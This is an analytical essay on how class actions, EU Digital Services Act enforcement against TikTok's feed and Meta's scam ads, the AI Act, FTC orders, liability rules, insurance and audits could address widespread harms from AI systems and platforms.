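A US class action lets one claimant sue for everyone in the same position. To win damages for a class, the claimants normally have to show that the questions they share outweigh those specific to each person. Job applicants screened by the same filter could plausibly show this, but it is much harder for people claiming an illness. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a class of people exposed to asbestos, partly because their exposures and injuries differed too much. This is why the school districts' cases share pretrial proceedings before one judge but remain separate claims.

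Statistics can sometimes replace individual proof. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), meat workers claimed pay for time spent putting on protective gear, which their employer hadn't recorded. The Supreme Court let them rely on averages from a sample because each worker could have used the same sample in an individual lawsuit. A similar argument might help applicants when a vendor has kept no logs. But the Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that every class member must have suffered a concrete harm to recover damages. A credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals, and only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could recover for the false labels. If anyone could identify the 10,000 people in the earlier example whose depression the feed didn't cause, they would face the same objection.

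The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied in national courts since June 2023, lets approved bodies such as consumer organisations sue on behalf of consumers under listed EU laws, including the DSA. A body asking a court to stop an unlawful practice doesn't have to prove that any consumer suffered a loss. For compensation, each country decides whether consumers must opt in to a case or are included unless they opt out, but consumers living in another country must always opt in. When each person's loss is small, this choice can greatly change the size of the claim. If 1% of 45 million users opted in to a case over lost sleep worth €3 a year to each, the company would face a claim for €1.35 million instead of €135 million.

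Article 54 of the DSA gives users a right to compensation for loss caused by a platform's breach of the act. It doesn't cover people who never used the service, and it contains no presumption of causation like those in the revised Product Liability Directive. If the Commission adopts a final decision against TikTok's design, national courts could not contradict it, so users wouldn't have to prove the breach again. They would still have to prove that a lawful design would have let them sleep longer, and how much longer. If the breach were only a poor risk assessment, they would also have to show that a proper one would have led TikTok to change the app.

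The Representative Actions Directive offers some help with that proof. Once a consumer organisation has presented the evidence reasonably available to it, a court can order the company to disclose more, within the limits of national procedure. The organisation could ask for the results of any experiment in which TikTok turned off autoplay or endless scroll and measured how late people stayed on the app.

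## Enforcement by regulators

The European Commission can fine a platform under the Digital Services Act (DSA) by proving only that the platform had a duty and breached it. Similarly, a food inspector can close a dirty kitchen without finding a customer who fell ill. A negligence claim also requires proof of a loss and proof that the breach caused it, so a consumer organisation that sues TikTok for compensation over lost sleep has to prove that the app made people lose sleep.

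### Articles 34 and 35

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to identify and assess systemic risks from the design or use of their services, including how their recommender systems, moderation and advertising affect those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as changing an interface or testing and adapting an algorithm. The European Commission needs evidence that a design can foreseeably harm people, but it doesn't have to show that the design probably harmed any particular person.

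A case normally goes through these steps:

1. The Commission requests documents and data, and opens formal proceedings if it suspects a breach.
2. It sends the company preliminary findings, which set out the alleged breach.
3. The company examines the Commission's file and replies in writing. The Commission also consults the European Board for Digital Services.
4. The Commission closes the case, accepts binding commitments from the company, or decides that the company broke the law. Peers describes commitments as in effect a settlement, because the company avoids a fine.
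5. If it finds a breach, the Commission can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover and require changes. It can add daily penalties if the company doesn't comply, and the company can appeal to the EU's courts.

In urgent cases the Commission can order temporary measures before it reaches a decision. In April 2024 it threatened to suspend a TikTok Lite programme that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the programme within two days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU.

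### TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches both articles. The more a user watches or likes one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, this can harm users when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. Martin reports that investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. The alleged harm comes from repetition, so deleting individual videos would not prevent it.

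TikTok had already identified this risk. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the company's 2025 risk report, which calls such material "Concentrated Content". TikTok didn't rate this material separately, but as part of a broad category that also includes extended use and dangerous challenges. It rated the category's risk medium-high before safeguards and medium after them, and cited its removal of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard, "dispersion", breaks up runs of similar videos that the rules allow, so the number of removals doesn't show whether dispersion works.

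The Commission says TikTok's dispersion of similar videos doesn't work well enough. Officials said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. Suppose dispersion cut the share of weight-loss videos in someone's feed from 40% to 36%. TikTok could truthfully report an improvement, but a person who watched 200 videos a day would still see 72 about weight loss.

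The investigators used internal documents and data from TikTok. They also studied about 20,000 videos with help from mental health professionals and specialists in system design. One official said the investigators hadn't needed the exact algorithm. They keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking the work. The number of videos alone is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. If 100 accounts had each supplied 200 videos, and videos within an account had a correlation of 0.1, the sample would carry about as much information as 960 independent videos (20,000 divided by 1 + 199 × 0.1).

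TikTok may have better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review that found TikTok had withheld safeguards against repeated exposure from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022. If TikTok assigned users to the group at random and recorded how long they watched, it has the baseline that outside researchers lack.

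The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), from the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, points out that the Commission does not explain what the tests should involve, and suggests an independent audit with published results. An audit could also check whether the proposed redesign helps, since someone with an eating disorder might explicitly ask for more weight-loss videos.

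TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

### Scam advertisements at Meta

On 3 December the Commission issued preliminary findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It says millions of these advertisements generated billions of impressions in the EU. Some use AI-generated or manipulated content to suggest that a public figure has profited from an investment. These typically lead to a fraudulent page that may ask for payment details.

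The Commission alleges that Meta did not properly assess how likely or severe this risk was. It also alleges that Meta failed to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting them. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta identified the risk in its first four annual risk reports, but the risk remained largely unchanged.

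Money lost to a scam is easy to count, unlike lost sleep. If one impression in 100,000 led to a loss of €500, 10,000 people would lose a total of €5 million for every billion impressions. Banks could probably identify many of these people, but the Commission doesn't have to identify them.

The Commission's evidence included public material from outside Meta, the company's answers to its questions, and complaints forwarded by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. The European consumer organisation BEUC says it also supplied evidence, gathered by 13 consumer groups. BEUC's director general says in *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* that Meta "rejected" nearly 43% of the advertisements flagged as illegal, apparently meaning it rejected the reports and left the advertisements up. This figure measures how Meta responded to reports, not how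 common scams are. The Commission doesn't name BEUC, so it is unclear how much it relied on this evidence.

The proposed remedies include verifying advertisers, making it easy to report advertisements in bulk, training human reviewers, and exchanging warnings with banks. Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million advertisements and 16 million accounts linked to scams in the past year, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how many scams Meta missed.

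Neither company has lost its case. Both can still change the Commission's mind, offer commitments or challenge a final decision in court.

### The role of audits and outside research

The legally required audits seem to have contributed little. The Commission doesn't mention them when describing its evidence against Meta. For February's findings on TikTok's addictive design, it lists risk reports, internal data, scientific research and interviews with experts, but not the audits (BHRRC's *European Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). This is unsurprising, since both companies' first auditors gave no conclusion on several duties under investigation.

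Outside research had more influence, at least in February. Amnesty International had also published several studies of TikTok's rabbit holes, most recently from France in October 2025, according to its *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok's addictive harms* (2026), but it is unclear whether the Commission used them. Direct testing helped in the case against the shopping platform Temu, where mystery tests found unsafe baby toys (The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys*).

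### Fines so far and the companies' objections

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: checkmarks, advertisement archive and data access | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| Temu: risk assessment | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million fine, May 2026 |
| AliExpress: illegal products | March 2024 | June 2025 | €550 million fine, July 2026 |
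| Meta: reporting and appeals | April 2024 | October 2025 | Binding commitments, November 2026 |
| TikTok: "For You" feed | February 2024 | November 2026 | Pending |
| Meta: scam advertisements | April 2024 | December 2026 | Pending |

The three fines total €870 million, and none concerns a feed's effect on mental health. AliExpress has 193 million users in the EU, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU fines AliExpress US$630 million over illegal products* (2026), so its fine comes to about €2.85 per user. That is close to the €3 a year in the earlier example of lost sleep, an amount nobody would sue over individually.

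Temu's case shows that a company can be fined for a poor risk assessment alone. According to Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service, including whether its recommender system amplified illegal products. In a statement published by Moedani, Temu called the fine disproportionate and said that the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and not its current systems. Because enforcement is slow, a decision may concern a service that has since changed, but if later improvements cancelled the penalty, a company could safely ignore the duty to assess risks until the Commission investigated. In October the EU backed Temu's plan for correcting the breach, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs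 its action plan* (2026).

TikTok's dispute raises a harder question about how far the act reaches. Edward Taelman, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, said that in its February findings the Commission was effectively telling TikTok to design a less "attractive" app (Crowell & Moring's *TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings*). A company can fairly ask how many similar videos in a row are too many, and the act gives no number. Isola notes that TikTok doesn't say in its report how much repetition it tolerates either. TikTok could strengthen its defence by publishing a limit and evidence that it protects people.

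### The EU AI Act

The AI Act takes a similar approach to the most capable general-purpose AI models. It covers systemic risks, which are those that could significantly affect the EU market through the models' reach, or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave.

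These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, seek access to source code, and evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

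The voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance concentrates on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The harm from a chatbot that made millions of people slightly lonelier would fit better under the DSA's risk to mental well-being, if the chatbot belonged to a designated service such as ChatGPT. The AI Act's preamble presumes that a model built into such a service meets the corresponding AI Act duties through the DSA's risk rules, unless it creates significant risks that the DSA doesn't cover.

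Separate rules for "high-risk" systems cover hiring filters and credit scoring. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once the rules apply, employers will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which could preserve the kind of records missing from the Workday case. But most developers of hiring filters will assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor.

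### Rite Aid and the deletion of models

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Under the agency's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so in principle the test suits diffuse harm.

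In December 2023 the FTC used this power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores. The agency alleged that the software produced thousands of false matches and was more likely to do so in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Over five days, the software generated more than 900 alerts for one person in more than 130 stores. Staff followed, searched or publicly accused customers because of false matches, and Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it.

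Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the software in the stores more than three years earlier. It accepted a settlement that banned it for five years from using face recognition for security. The company also had to delete the photographs it had collected and any models or algorithms developed from them.

Deleting a model stops a company from benefiting from data it should not have collected or used. Deletion is less suitable for a harmful feed, because the company could train a replacement with the same goal. If TikTok deleted its recommender and trained another to maximise viewing time, the new one would probably lead users to similar harmful content. Deletion would also be a drastic remedy for a large general-purpose model if only a tiny part of its training data were unlawful.

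### Public enforcement and private lawsuits

Public enforcement deals better than private lawsuits with the two main obstacles to claims over diffuse harm, because a regulator doesn't have to prove what made a particular person ill or rely on an individual finding it worthwhile to sue. A regulator can also demand internal data before anyone has a strong case, and seek a redesign that protects every user. For a harm like lost sleep, public enforcement is probably the only practical way to act soon.

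Enforcement by regulators depends on staff and time. The European Commission issued findings about TikTok's feed 33 months after opening the case. It has been investigating rabbit holes on Instagram since May 2024 and, according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, had issued no findings on them by early November 2026. New York's regulator found one potential violation of the hiring-audit law where the state's auditors found 17.

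Political support for enforcement can also change. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined X, the US government barred a former EU commissioner and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country. The same month, the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. A private claimant doesn't need a government's permission to continue a lawsuit, which can uncover internal documents that a regulator never requested.

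Private lawsuits are also much better at compensating people. DSA fines go to the EU budget. The FTC lost its main route to court-ordered refunds in 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital v. FTC* that the law the agency had relied on didn't authorise them. The FTC's settlement with Rite Aid paid customers nothing.

American state attorneys general combine some strengths of both approaches, since they can sue for money and negotiate design changes. Meta's settlement with 47 states is worth up to $17.1 billion, while the largest DSA fine the company could face for one breach is about $12 billion, based on its 2025 revenue. But the settlement money goes to the states, and a teenager who became ill would still have to bring her own claim.

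In the EU, such a claimant could rely on a final decision against TikTok. If the Commission accepted commitments instead, TikTok might change its feed sooner, but she would have no finding of a breach to rely on.

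## Choosing a liability rule for systemic harm

A teenager who wants compensation from a platform has to sue under whatever liability rule the courts and lawmakers have chosen, and several scholars think AI needs a different one. Whether liability would work better than regulation depends on four things, according to Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*:

- **Knowledge.** A company that understands a risk better than officials do can pick the best precaution itself, which favours liability.
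- **Ability to pay.** A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, which favours regulation.
- **The chance of a lawsuit.** If victims are unlikely to sue, the company again has too little reason to take care.
- **Administrative costs.** Courts have work to do only after something goes wrong, whereas regulators have to supervise careful companies too.

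These considerations conflict for a video feed that shortens each user's sleep by two minutes a night. The platform knows more than any regulator and can afford to pay, but nobody sues over a €3 loss, and proving each user's loss would cost far more. When a small company sells hiring filters, rejected applicants may well sue, but the company may not have the money to pay them.

Lawmakers can combine liability with regulation, which is generally the best approach in Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984). A regulator that can't tell which companies are riskiest has to set one standard for all of them, and liability gives the riskiest companies a reason to exceed it.

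### What a precaution is worth to the company

Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of causing €5 billion in harm, so the expected harm is €100 million. A €30 million precaution that halved the chance would prevent €50 million of expected harm, leaving society €20 million better off. A company that always had to pay for the harm would take the precaution. But if only one case in five leads to liability, the precaution saves the company €10 million in expected liability, which is less than it costs, so the company won't take it.

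Courts could restore the incentive by multiplying damages by five. In general, if q is the chance that harm leads to liability, the right multiplier is 1/q. The company can't pay more than its assets, however, so it takes the precaution only if

cost < q × (fall in the chance of harm) × (damages or assets, whichever is smaller)

Multiplied damages here would be €25 billion. A company with €10 billion in assets would lose all of it if found liable, but the precaution would reduce its expected liability by only 0.2 × 0.01 × €10 billion, or €20 million. The precaution would be worth buying only if the company had at least €15 billion in assets.

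Multipliers work better when many people each have a small claim. If a fifth of the victims sue every time and each receives five times their loss, the total bill is €5 billion, and a company with €3 billion in assets has enough to lose. But q, the share of victims who sue, is hard to estimate. If it were actually one half, a multiplier of five would make the company willing to spend up to €125 million to prevent €50 million of harm.

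### Negligence or strict liability

Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Skipping the €30 million precaution would therefore be negligent. A careful company owes nothing under this rule, so taking the precaution saves it all of its expected liability, which is €20 million when one case in five succeeds. That is double the saving under strict liability but still less than the precaution costs.

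One proposal would treat failure to audit as negligence. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa argued in 2021 that employers' duty of care towards applicants already creates an "auditing imperative" for hiring software. Courts have required uncommon precautions before. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, though few tugs had them. Under a duty to audit, a rejected applicant would not have to work out what the developer should have done differently, but would still have to show that a proper audit would have found the fault. A company could also meet a loosely worded duty by hiring a lenient auditor.

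Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI, thinks negligence is too hard to prove. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his argument, he writes that a claimant has to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that courts don't count "don't build it" as such a step. He prefers strict liability for the most advanced systems. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares their developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger, who must pay for the damage however careful they were. Under this rule, a developer would have to weigh every option, including releasing the system later.

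The existing doctrine covers uncommon activities that carry a high risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care. A court might apply it to an AI model that can run cyberattacks, but hiring filters and video feeds are common and pose no such physical risk, so lawmakers would have to extend the doctrine to cover them. Doing so could also deter useful products, because a developer would pay for all the harm its product caused but receive only part of the benefit.

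Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be the main tool for governing AI. He was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil expects liability to work because many AI harms, unlike the damage from greenhouse gases, will be traceable to one company's system. His argument is weaker for diffuse harms such as lost sleep and a slightly more polarized electorate, which are more like greenhouse gas damage, and for these van der Merwe and his colleagues have the better case.

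### Harm too large for anyone to pay

Weil points out in Noema that once an accident is big enough to bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, any further harm costs the company nothing. He proposes charging companies for the largest risks in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Courts would award these damages when an AI system caused a harm that the company could pay for and that was related to a possible catastrophe.

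For example, suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing €10 trillion in damage, an expected harm of €10 million. It also has a 1% chance of a smaller accident of the same kind, costing €100 million. To make the developer pay for that expected harm in advance, a court would have to add €1 billion (€10 million divided by 0.01) to the damages for the smaller accident. But if the chance of catastrophe were one in 100,000, the court would have to add €10 billion, and no court could tell which estimate was correct.

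*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that harms correlated with a catastrophe may be hard to find. Weil concedes that his proposal would work poorly if small accidents rarely precede large ones. He also accepts that a company might prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore tie the award to how much the best ways of preventing the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk.

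American law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that hasn't happened. He thinks legislation is the more likely route, but a statute couldn't remove the constitutional limits on punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be valid, and the award in the example is ten times.

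Kolt instead proposes regulation to address rare, society-wide harm. He calls such events "algorithmic black swans", disasters that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. His five principles for regulators are anticipation, diversification, scalability, experimentation and recalibrating risk. Roughly, he argues that regulators should look for large risks before they materialise, try several approaches at once, choose ones that can keep up as AI spreads, learn from trials, and give more weight to rare disasters.

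Kolt's definition points to a weakness of negligence law. After a disaster, a jury may find it obvious in hindsight, but a company that didn't foresee it had no reason to prevent it. But Kolt's own approach doesn't determine who pays, and it is hard to judge whether officials are preparing for the right disaster until one happens.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could help compensate victims when the company responsible can't pay. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends clear liability and mandatory insurance for AI, based on the experience of nuclear power. Insurers would then have a financial reason to study the risks and promote safer designs, though Trout doesn't think they could fully replace regulators. Under the US nuclear scheme, each operator buys about $500 million of private cover per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute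 to a pool that brings the total to around $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides what to do.

Weil would require more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't buy an affordable policy couldn't train or release the system, so a more cautious insurer could stop an overly optimistic developer.

The AI insurance market is currently much too small for this. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put the highest limit on a dedicated AI policy at $50 million, about 1% of the harm in the €5 billion example. They think limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in that forecast.

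Failures that share a cause are the hardest problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a €1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will rarely see more than 20. If the companies all use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer may see no claims for decades and then face a €1 billion bill. The average cost is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second. Trout and colleagues report that three providers' models account for over 80% of deployments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 AI threats and finds no product that covers losses of this kind across many insurers.

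### Insurers' AI exclusions

For years, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because their wording didn't mention AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude such losses. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to claims from any use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

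In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes claims over physical injury, damaged property and wrongs such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, considers the exclusions a rational response to uncertainty, because AI can turn one mistake into thousands of identical claims. For example, a badly calibrated inspection system could approve an entire defective production run.

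Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' AI exclusion forms. It is less clear how many policies now contain them. According to Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Verisk's head of liability forms didn't know in July how many insurers had adopted the company's wording, and some insurers may prefer to charge extra for AI risks. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

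Verisk defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses". A chatbot clearly qualifies, but lawyers could argue in court over whether a hiring score is a response. Discrimination claims usually fall under a separate employment policy, and Leung and colleagues note that insurers selling those policies increasingly ask for documented controls against bias.

An insurance exclusion can leave the victim with nothing to collect, even though the company is still liable. If insurance were compulsory, an exclusion would also make the requirement much stricter than lawmakers intended, because a company that couldn't buy cover would have to stop operating.

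Insurers could strengthen auditing. Trout and colleagues want them to use audit reports when setting terms and to charge lower premiums when a company gives evaluators deeper access. The audited company may prefer a lenient auditor, but an insurer has reason to want a strict one because it pays for harm caused by problems the auditor misses. However, insurers competing for customers may lower their standards, and none will charge for harm that nobody sues over.

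### Funds and levies

A compensation fund can pay people without a lawsuit. The US vaccine injury programme, for example, is funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, and pays injured people without requiring proof of fault. A similar annual levy of €3 per user on a platform could pay for sleep clinics or research if sending each user €3 were impractical.

The amount of the levy has to depend on the product's design. A platform that pays €3 per user whatever it does has no financial reason to turn off autoplay. If an audit found that a new design had halved the lost sleep, the levy should fall to €1.50. A platform could easily run an experiment large enough to measure the change in lost sleep, and an outside body could check the result.

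State backing is more controversial. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that government-backed funds could make the public cover the losses while companies keep the profits. Companies might also take more risks if they knew the state would pay. The case for public money is stronger when the government helped create the risk, for instance by deploying the system.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, the companion to Trout's paper on nuclear power, proposes that the government charge developers fees and act as insurer of last resort for risks that no insurer will take. The government would return the fees as grants for safety research through quadratic financing, a formula that favours projects with broad support. A project's funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four companies each gave a project €1 million, it would receive (4 × √1,000,000)²,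 or €16 million, if the budget allowed. If one company alone gave €4 million, the project would receive only €4 million. The grants would help with research that benefits all developers and that none wants to fund alone, but they wouldn't compensate anyone for harm.

### Small companies and open models

A €200,000 audit would cost a company with annual revenue of €2 million 10% of that revenue, and a company with €100 billion 0.0002%. Illinois avoids this problem by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less from its audit law. But a small vendor's filter can still reject thousands of people, and a large company could move a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets. For hiring and lending, the number of people affected would be a better threshold than revenue.

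Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, can't monitor every use or recall a faulty version, and many earn nothing from their models. Holding them liable for all later misuse could end open releases, along with the white-box testing that outsiders can do on these models without permission. But exempting them completely would let a rich company escape liability by publishing its weights. A reasonable compromise would hold the developer responsible for faults it could have found before release, and anyone who later modified the model responsible for the changes. The EU's product liability rules take a similar approach to commercial developers.

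### How much protection a clean audit should give

An audit could protect a company from liability completely, create a presumption in its favour, or count as evidence. California considered all three options for SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the bill, describes how full protection would have worked. The attorney general would have designated private certifiers. If one of them had certified an AI system, people injured by the system could not have recovered damages from its developer or users, except for intentional misconduct.

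Supporters, including a group of academics, argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies and that independent experts could update safety standards more quickly. Those who took part would get protection from lawsuits in return. The committee objected that if a company noticed serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, used it anyway and killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family would have no claim. It also warned that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself.

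Consumer lawyers pointed out that courts can already consider a company's compliance with good standards. Groups concerned with children and technology feared that a developer could recklessly cut corners and still be immune. Business groups also opposed the bill, but the committee quotes them objecting to vague terms, the attorney general's lack of technical expertise and the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies.

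In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace full protection with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. This would probably have helped developers less than it sounds. In a negligence case the claimant already has to prove carelessness, and the court could have set the presumption aside once it found admissible evidence against it. In a strict liability case the presumption would have had no effect, because the developer's care isn't in dispute.

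By July 2026, the summary of California's SB 813 no longer included any protection from liability, and under the bill, failing to meet a state standard would not by itself make a company liable (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026)). Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that the governor had signed the bill. In the text GovBuddy reproduces, the enacted statute treats an audit done to the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

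That seems right, because the value of a clean audit depends on the auditor. Suppose 20% of hiring filters have a serious fault. If a strict auditor passes 95% of the sound filters and 30% of the faulty ones, a filter that passes has about a 7% chance of being faulty (0.06 out of 0.82). If a lenient auditor passes 98% of the sound filters and 90% of the faulty ones, the chance is still about 19%, so its approval is almost no evidence that a filter is sound. A court that hears evidence about the audit can distinguish the strict auditor from the lenient one, but a rule of full protection would treat their approvals identically.

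Full protection from liability is easier to defend when the government reviews the product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that approval by the Food and Drug Administration blocks many lawsuits over high-risk medical devices. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application. A company can't choose a more lenient agency or threaten to take its business elsewhere.

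### When it pays not to look

The California committee also feared that companies using certified AI would avoid examining its dangers so that nobody could accuse them of causing harm intentionally. Ordinary negligence law can have a similar effect. Suppose the company in the earlier example, with a 2% chance of causing €5 billion in harm, could run a cheap test that would reveal the fault and the €30 million precaution. It would be held liable in one case in five if it didn't test, but in four in five if it had a damning report in its files. The table shows its expected costs, excluding the price of the test.

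| Company's choice | Ordinary negligence | Negligence with a duty to audit |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | €20 million | €80 million |
| Test and ignore the result | €80 million | €80 million |
| Test and take the precaution | €30 million | €30 million |

Under ordinary negligence, a company does best by not finding out whether its system causes harm. A duty to audit changes that if courts treat a skipped audit as seriously as an ignored audit report. Strict liability discourages testing less than negligence does, because liability doesn't depend on what the company knew. An audit report could still help a claimant prove causation.

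Companies sometimes propose making internal audits privileged, so that claimants can't obtain them. In the example, a blanket privilege would reduce the cost of testing and ignoring the result to €20 million, which is less than the €30 million cost of the precaution. The privilege would therefore remove the company's reason to avoid the test without giving it a reason to act on the result.

The better argument for privilege is that a test revealing a fault in this year's hiring filter also gives evidence to everyone the same filter rejected last year. Congress addressed this problem for lenders in 1996. If a lender tests its own treatment of applicants, for example by sending in pairs of testers, and corrects any likely violation it finds, rejected applicants can't obtain the results. The privilege doesn't cover analysis of the lender's existing loan files. A similar rule for hiring filters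 would be narrower than the privilege covering Workday's bias tests, which applied whether or not Workday fixed anything.

Even a conditional privilege can keep useful evidence out of court. Internal records were among the most important evidence in the cases against Meta, and a broad privilege might have excluded the company's 2020 experiment on quitting Facebook. The US Environmental Protection Agency instead reduces or waives penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them within 21 days and promptly correct them. This is probably the better model for systemic harm, because it rewards companies for looking for problems without hiding what they find.

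### Which rule for which harm

| Type of harm | Most suitable rule | Use of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment by a hiring filter or lender | Discrimination law with a duty to audit | Evidence, or a rebuttable presumption of care if the company didn't choose the auditor |
| Serious injury to an identifiable person | Product liability or negligence | Evidence of what the company knew and did |
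| An illness that the product caused in only a minority of cases | Proportional liability, or penalties sought by a state | Evidence of exposure and of the average effect |
| Tiny losses to millions of people | Regulation, or a levy that falls as the harm falls | Basis for setting the levy |
| Damage to elections or public debate | Regulation | Check on whether the company met its duties |
| A catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for | Safety rules before release, plus strict liability and compulsory insurance up to the amount companies can cover | Condition for release and for insurance |
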